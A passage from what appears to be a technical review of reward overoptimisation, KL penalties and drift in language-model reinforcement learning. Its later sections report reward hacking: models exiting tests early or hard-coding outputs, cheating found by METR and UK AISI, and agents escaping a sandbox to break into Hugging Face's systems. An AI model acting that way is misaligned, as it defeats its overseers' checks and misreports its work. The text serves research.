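KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a much higher KL divergence. A policy can increase its KL divergence a lot by changing wording that neither reward model scores, and a change that adds little KL divergence can still alter its behaviour substantially. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

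Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh answers during training would help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gold score becomes d × (a − b × log d + b × log k). Retraining would then reduce the loss from unfamiliar text, but not the part of regressional error that a already includes. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula can't hold for very large k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit.

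### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula given earlier for the ideal KL-penalised policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

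DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the formula predicts the human choices. The policy has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality can also fall when a model is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to a reference model. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak, the largest models often did best only a quarter of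 the way through their first pass over the data.

The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. Smaller models also relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still fell.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than they support any particular formula.

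Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparison data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each and C nothing, or gives A and B 1% each and C 98%, even though nobody judged C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

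### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their mathematical model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

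gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, on K, explains why gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence at first. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the second limit by about 41%, ignoring the other constants.

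Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment rules out rapid growth with M but barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels and the same proxy, log M fitted slightly better.

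Their proof also helps explain why true quality can fall. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy can't lower quality on average, so limited data alone can only make quality level off. For quality to fall, the reward model must generalise incorrectly from its data, like the straight line that predicted quality would still be rising at 1,200 words.

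Accuracy tests may not reveal such mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their judgements as text. Those that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed test sets, but usually lost that advantage once a policy trained against them. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting human choices was not clearly related to the quality of the resulting summaries.

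### Would people see the same fall?

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human raters, and they name two reasons for caution. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and the experiment leaves out that source of error. The gold model and the proxy may also make similar mistakes. If both overrate a certain kind of answer, the gold score will stay high after a person would have noticed a decline, so the experiment could underestimate the decline.

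The best evidence from human judges predates the work of Gao and colleagues. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-n to select summaries from up to 2,048 candidates, scoring them with either learned reward models or ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE produced worse summaries, and quality began to fall much sooner as optimisation increased. People also judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be about equally good at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same relationship with their gold model.

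Most later studies still rely on models as judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges the gap between synthetic and real settings, but uses GPT-4o instead of human judges because they are expensive and too slow to evaluate a model throughout training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that optimising for approval can go wrong with real users, but a single incident can't show how quality changes as optimisation increases. The evidence that quality can peak and then decline is fairly good, but the exact formulas have little support from human judgements.

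### Why a perfectly safe proxy is so rare

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any proxy is safe however hard one optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 proxy point while cleaning the other two rooms earns none, even though that is worth 2 points to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no fixed cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

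That safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house on 45% of days and does nothing on the others. It averages 0.9 proxy points and 1.35 true points a day. If it instead cleans only the attic every day, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1.

The same argument works in general. An unhackable proxy and the true reward must share a best policy and a worst one, so we can rescale both measures to give these policies 1 and 0. Another policy might then score 0.8 on the proxy but 0.6 on the true reward. A random mixture that follows the best policy 70% of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 0.7 on both. Moving from the mixture to the original policy therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This can be avoided only if the two rescaled measures agree on every policy.

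Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant, which makes it useless for training. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help. Non-trivial exceptions always exist when the set of policies is finite, but a language model's set is infinite because the probabilities of its words can vary continuously.

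Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even ones that training would never reach. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy score and a high true reward, but training a robot to wash dishes wouldn't realistically lead to that policy. A hackable proxy may therefore still work well in practice.

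*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers fear. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and counts one as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition. Under the newer definition, the proxy that rewards length without limit is hackable, but the proxy with equal, independent noise is not, because selecting on it always leaves quality above the starting point.

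Under either definition, whether a proxy is safe depends on which policies training can reach. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who keep using rewards have to either restrict those policies or limit how far they optimise.

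## Ways to keep the output close to human text

Developers most often limit drift with a KL penalty, which subtracts β × KL(policy‖reference) from the reward. The reference model learned much of its language from people, so a policy that stays near it should keep most of that language. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty would barely change wording that the reward doesn't score, but real training doesn't reach that policy.

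### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let p(y) be the policy's probability of writing a text y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

J = average of r(y) − β × KL(p‖q)

where the average is over texts the policy writes. To derive the formula given earlier for the best policy, define a target distribution

t(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

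Here Z is the sum of q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × [log t(y) − log q(y) + log Z]

When this replaces r(y) in J, the terms in log q(y) cancel and leave

J = β × log Z − β × KL(p‖t)

The policy can't change the first part. The second part is zero if p equals t and negative otherwise, so t is the best policy.

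Suppose a model can give three replies, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 |
| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

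At β = 1, the reward multiplies C's odds against A by e^3, or about 20. C started out 90 times less likely than A, so A remains the most common reply. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e^12, or about 163,000, and the reference model's probabilities hardly affect which reply is most common.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. That rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well the possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results. Here the reference model supplies the prior, e^(r/β) plays the role of the fit to the evidence, and the best policy is the updated distribution. In the example with β = 1, the prior favours A over C by 90 to 1 and the evidence favours C over A by 20 to 1, so A stays ahead by about 4.5 to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points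 out that this result was already known in research that treats control as a form of inference.

The Bayesian reading explains why a policy trained without a penalty loses variety. With no prior to preserve, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible text, so a better reward model alone can't prevent it. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β.

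### What the ideal policy would preserve

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z lies between 1 and e^(1/β). The log-probability of a text changes by r/β − log Z, so it can't rise or fall by more than 1/β. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. At β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which is no restriction in practice.

The limit applies to every text that people write, so KL(people‖model) can exceed its starting value by at most 1/β. This also limits drift as *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* defines it. The paper proves that capping drift also caps reward, but the lost reward can be very small. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time.

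The formula also applies when only the answer earns a reward. Two rollouts with the same answer then get the same reward, so their relative odds are the same under the ideal policy as under the reference model. Among rollouts that reach a given answer, the ideal policy therefore distributes its reasoning exactly as the reference model did.

The overall mix of reasoning can still change. Suppose the reference model reasons in English 90% of the time and mixes languages the other 10%, and is right in 10% of the English cases and 30% of the mixed ones. Out of every 100 rollouts, 9 are then correct with English reasoning and 3 are correct with mixed-language reasoning. If β is small enough that nearly every answer becomes correct, mixed-language reasoning rises from 10% of rollouts to 25%. It stops there however long training continues, because at the optimum, selection for correct answers is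 the only source of change.

This preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If one in ten of the reference model's correct answers follows unsound reasoning, so will one in ten of the ideal policy's. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a related problem in training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. When the penalty adds up over tokens, changing a long chain of thought incurs a larger penalty than changing a short answer. The paper argues that training then mostly changes the answer. The reasoning would stay readable, but it could become a poor guide to why the model answered as it did.

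### Why training ends up elsewhere

Many recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use a very weak penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports β = 0.001 for both R1-Zero and the first reward stage of R1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. If training had reached the optimum in each period, the exponents would have added up, and the combined effect would have matched a single penalty with β of about 0.00004.

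*DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. That is a reason to expect a penalty to hinder learning, but it doesn't show that moving so far is harmless to readers.

Other developers had trouble without a penalty. *APO* (2025) compares runs on mathematical questions about images. The model without a penalty did better at first, then declined, while the one with a penalty kept improving and scored higher on general benchmarks throughout. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it stabilises training and preserves entropy, but periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty doesn't dominate the updates. These results concern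 accuracy and stability on different tasks, and don't establish how strong the penalty must be to keep a model's wording close to human usage.

Even a strong penalty may not do what its formula says. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training software estimates it from the tokens in the rollouts. Let u be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Two common estimates are

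- K1 = −log u
- K3 = u − 1 − log u

Both estimates give the right KL divergence on average. K3 is usually less noisy because u − 1 averages zero and cancels some of the random variation. However, an estimate with the right average can still produce an update in the wrong direction. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for each estimate when developers subtract it from the reward and when they add it to the training loss. The researchers then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

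| Estimate | As part of the reward | As part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | No effect on average, unstable training |
| K3 | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

K1 in the loss only adds noise. It has no average effect because the gradients of the log-probabilities cancel out across all the texts a policy might write, which is also why a baseline doesn't bias REINFORCE. The usual version of GRPO puts K3 in the loss. For each token, its average gradient is that of the KL with the order reversed, KL(reference‖policy). This penalty mostly discourages the policy from dropping things the reference model used to write, and the formula for the best policy no longer describes what the training aims for. Shah and colleagues found that the version with the correct gradient gave better results, both on mathematics and on science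 questions outside the training data, but they didn't measure wording.

Estimates of divergence also become less reliable as outputs get longer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) considers rewarding a model directly for its divergence from another policy, but rejects the idea partly because the noise in a single rollout's estimate grows with the number of tokens. In long reasoning, this noise can outweigh the rest of the training signal.

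Even if the penalty and its estimate were perfect, another cause of drift would remain. Each update uses only a few rollouts, and chance differences between them build up over training. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolated this effect in a simulation with 300 possible responses, in which two groups of responses were correct and earned the same reward. When the groups started out equally likely and each update used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, one group gradually became more likely than the other. With unlimited rollouts, they would have stayed equally likely.

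The lag becomes hard to reverse once a group is rare, because a way of writing that no longer appears in the rollouts can't earn a reward. In 832 of 900 runs, which included some with unequal groups, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch contained fewer than one of its responses on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered in the next 200 steps, even though all had a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05.

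### Staying close without a penalty

However, there is evidence that reward training tends to keep a model near its starting point by itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The example solutions for SFT came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

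Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. As GRPO raised success on the new task, the other scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar success only by losing older abilities, especially in mathematics. The GRPO model's internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed closer to the original model's, with a similarity of 0.94 compared with 0.56 for the SFT model, on a scale where 1 means the representations match.

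Forgetting correlated with KL(starting model‖trained model), measured on the new task. A simple curve fitted to this KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a much smaller network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. In the chemistry task, a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method trained on another model's right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. In the digit task, SFT beat reward training when its labels came from the correct distribution nearest to the starting model. SFT therefore need not move a model far if the examples are close to what the model would already write.

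There is also a proof for rewards of 0 and 1. Let s be the starting model's success rate. Discarding its failures and keeping its successes in their original proportions gives a policy that always succeeds, at a KL divergence of log(1/s) from the starting model. No other policy that always succeeds is closer, and the KL-penalised optimum converges to this policy as β approaches zero. Under certain conditions, REINFORCE-style training converges to the nearest successful policy that the model can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

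Later results partly support this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less than SFT did and made them forget less. But the distance a model moves does not, by itself, reliably predict how much it forgets. In that paper, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two small training runs with almost identical drift, by a different measure, in which one model retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%.

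*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, pointing out that comparisons of SFT with reward training change many things at once. In its experiments, a small student model learned to match a larger teacher model's token probabilities on text written by one or the other. Forgetting depended little on which model wrote the text and heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high.

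This weakens the general claim that training a model on its own text prevents forgetting. It doesn't overturn the earlier experiment, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates for both methods and compared the best results. A teacher's probabilities for every token are also a very different signal from one reward per rollout. In a side result that may be their most relevant finding for language, Piskorz and colleagues found that students that learned from their own text picked up less of the teacher's style, provided the training measured KL divergence with the student first.

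### How a small movement can still be visible

*RL's Razor* says that reward training tends to find solutions close to the starting model, but even the closest solution may not be very close. If the starting model succeeds half the time, the closest policy that always succeeds is 0.69 nats away. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* uses this difference to reconcile the two bodies of evidence, with models drifting little on familiar tasks and more on new ones.

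A few nats are also enough to change a model's style noticeably. Suppose a model opened 1% of its solutions with "Alright". Opening all of them that way, with nothing else changed, would be a shift of 4.6 nats. Over a 1,000-token solution, that is less than 0.005 nats per token, yet readers would notice. The benchmarks in these studies measure knowledge and skills, so a model could do well on all of them despite such a change in style.

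Staying close to the base model doesn't always keep the output close to what the user needs. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, the return to a dominant language came with a sharp fall in performance in less common languages. That return may well have been a small change from the base model, but it was a large one for someone reading Korean.

Another reason for caution is that the main experiments used a model with only 3 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of frontier models remains unknown.

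### Anchoring the model with examples

A KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point by adding a numerical penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of the original. Developers can also keep the model close by continuing to train it on example text during reward training. Seeded iterated learning used examples in a similar way to preserve the English of translation agents.

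The difficulty is to preserve old behaviour without undoing what the reward has taught. Li and colleagues had the starting model write 128 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They kept a few correct and varied ones per problem, then trained with GRPO and replayed the stored solutions by SFT. In their version, a solution is replayed only if its tokens have on average become less likely than they were at the start. Each token in it then gets the weight

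weight = 1 − (current probability / starting probability)

or zero if the token has become more likely. A token at half its old probability gets a weight of 0.5, and one at a tenth gets 0.9. The table shows average scores over six benchmarks for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
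| SFT on the stored solutions | 22.2% | 43.5% |
| GRPO with constant SFT | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO with targeted replay | 24.9% | 46.9% |

Constant imitation removed most of GRPO's gain on single attempts, while targeted replay kept all of it. The evidence that targeted replay beats plain GRPO when the model gets eight attempts is weaker. Most of the 1.5-point lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the model trained with replay solved three more. Targeted replay also requires 960,000 solutions before reward training begins, though developers can reuse them in later runs.

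The stored solutions come from the model itself, so they preserve the language it had at the start, which may differ from human text. Human solutions would tie the output to human text more directly. But Li and colleagues note that solutions from outside experts are often improbable under the current policy, which can make them less effective as training examples.

Another option is to improve the starting point, as DeepSeek did by first training R1 to imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. This should help because, under the formula for the best policy, choices that don't affect the reward keep the odds they had in the reference model, which here already writes clearly. Creating such data also takes little compute. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, all of the SFT data, including later rounds, took about 3% of the GPU hours spent on R1-Zero and R1 together.

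DeepSeek had left this step out of R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. R1 and R1-Zero differ in several other ways, so the published results don't show whether human patterns have this effect or how much of R1's readability came from the examples.

Lowering the sampling temperature can also help. In R1's second stage of reward training, DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. The drawback is that the model tries fewer unusual solutions.

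### Rewarding readability and auditing the reward

DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning to one language was a simple proportion, which it added to the other rewards:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English, a 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 Chinese words would get a language reward of 0.95. Removing the Chinese words would add only 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. But when every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's scaling turns these small differences into advantages as large as those from differences in correctness. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems the model can already solve.

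DeepSeek measured the loss of performance mentioned earlier on a model with 7 billion parameters and found it slight, a small sacrifice for text that more people can read. But the reward measures only which language each word belongs to, so "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would get a full score for English. More generally, any score on the reasoning itself can improve its wording without improving the model's behaviour.

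Length is even easier to score, but it is an even weaker measure of clarity. In the experiments described earlier, tight limits removed useful calculation and high minimum lengths produced filler. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a model that had begun to leave its reasoning section empty. The researchers added a reward for length, and in some rollouts the model earned it by repeating the empty markers for reasoning and answers.

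Developers can instead look for side effects in the rewards they already use. When DeepSeek built the data for its helpfulness reward model, it made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which removes length as a false clue to quality. A stronger language model's judgement can depend on which answer comes first, so DeepSeek had each pair judged four times in random order and discarded pairs whose scores differed only slightly. The reward model then scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning.

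These precautions were not enough. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming competitions. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. Checking the model with a test independent of the reward takes little extra work, because developers already run benchmarks during training, but it reveals only damage that lowers a benchmark score.

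Changes in wording need a different check. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without the creature words on the same task, so that the task's difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. Developers could run the same comparison on thousands of words and phrases before a habit spreads, using rollouts they have already generated. It would work best for words that stand out. A count of "watchers" might show that the word was becoming more common, but someone would still have to read the text to notice that its meaning had changed.

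## Earning the score without doing the task

Reward training can go wrong in a model's actions as well as in its wording. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an early case in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not favour the one the designers wanted.

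Language models that work as agents, running commands and editing files, can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

### Passing a coding test without solving the problem

An automatic check on code typically runs the program on a few inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If a comparison fails, the run ends with an error. If the run ends normally, the checker records a pass.

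*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment with two ways to get around such a check. A program can call a command that ends the run normally before any comparison. It can also recognise each tested input and return the expected output instead of computing it. The environment contains 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution fails.

Trial and error finds these routes the same way it finds solutions. Suppose a model tries the early exit once in 1,000 rollouts, and training covers 1,000 problems with eight rollouts each. About eight rollouts will contain the exit. If the other seven rollouts in a group solve the problem honestly, all the rewards are equal and the exit gets no reinforcement. It is reinforced only when some of the seven fail, and most strongly when they all do, because GRPO gives a large advantage to a lone success. The same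 few tokens also work on every problem, whereas an honest solution works on only one, so training can reinforce the exploit across the whole dataset.

A model may learn an exploit from its training examples rather than discover it by chance. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a small environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that tests its answer. They could check the mathematics separately, so they could count exactly how often a passing answer was wrong. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the SFT examples contained tampering, and later reinforcement learning made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A model that has learned to cheat could therefore pass the behavior on to models trained on its outputs.

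### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

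The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the existing state of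 the art.

METR adds that cheating rates can depend on the wording of the tasks and prompts as well as on the model. It was partly reassured that the cheating was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

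The problem affects models from more than one company. Every model sometimes tried to cheat in the cybersecurity tests covered by *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The measured rates are lower bounds because UK AISI relied on an automated monitor that can miss cases.

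Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability across the five models. UK AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. That is plausible, but a modest trend would be hard to see with so few models. A configuration error made one test impossible, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

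### Motive and training in the Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a similar test called ExploitGym. Agents in this test are supposed to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

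Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They conclude that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as specified. These agents had found another way to generate the flags, but mistakenly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. So they searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how to get past the scorer.

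OpenAI's own report, also from August 2026, instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The account by Wijk and colleagues fits the details better, because agents that could already produce a flag had little use for a stolen one. But Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found errors in its work. The reports also agree that the agents' attempts to disguise what they had done were aimed at the automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

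Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. Its researchers searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original program, copied the program into its submission and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

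In other cases, the supplied tools could not complete the task. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time directly, which also earned a reward. This kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

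Impossible tasks seem to have mattered in the evaluation too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate. The calculation with eight rollouts would predict this, because when honest work never succeeds, training can only reinforce other ways of earning the score.

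OpenAI's evidence does not show that reward caused all of the increase, since the models also became more capable during training and might have found more exploits for that reason. Repeating the training with the flaws fixed would be a cleaner test. It is also hard to say exactly what training should discourage because, as OpenAI notes, users sometimes want the model to find a hidden shortcut.

### From one exploit to other misbehaviour

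Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as skipping tests, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding environments from the company's real training.

Anthropic's researchers taught a model about several exploits, either through prompts or by training it on invented articles describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits then misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing coding checks. Training on the invented articles alone did not have this effect, which suggests the reward training caused it.

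Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier. When the prompt included a description of the exploits and an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most conditions. When the models' information about the exploits came only from about 70,000 invented documents, the Olmo models learned to use the exploits but the GPT-OSS models did not.

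The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. In the four Olmo runs based on documents, the average rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the model misbehaved 65% of the time. A comparison model that trained on the same tasks with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so reward hacking can't explain the whole rate. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reward training began, contrary to Anthropic's result. Perhaps the documents taught those models to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

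*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper from OpenAI, also reported mixed results for versions of GPT-4o that had learned to reward hack. They scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. But an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in them than in the original model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice.

Together these results make it fairly clear that the habit can spread but doesn't always. Anthropic's models and training methods are not public, so outsiders can't easily find out what made the effect stronger there.

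Golechha and colleagues also found that, with a stronger KL penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted an exploit. This fits the argument in the previous section that a penalty can preserve the reasoning while training changes the answer.

### Permission in the prompt

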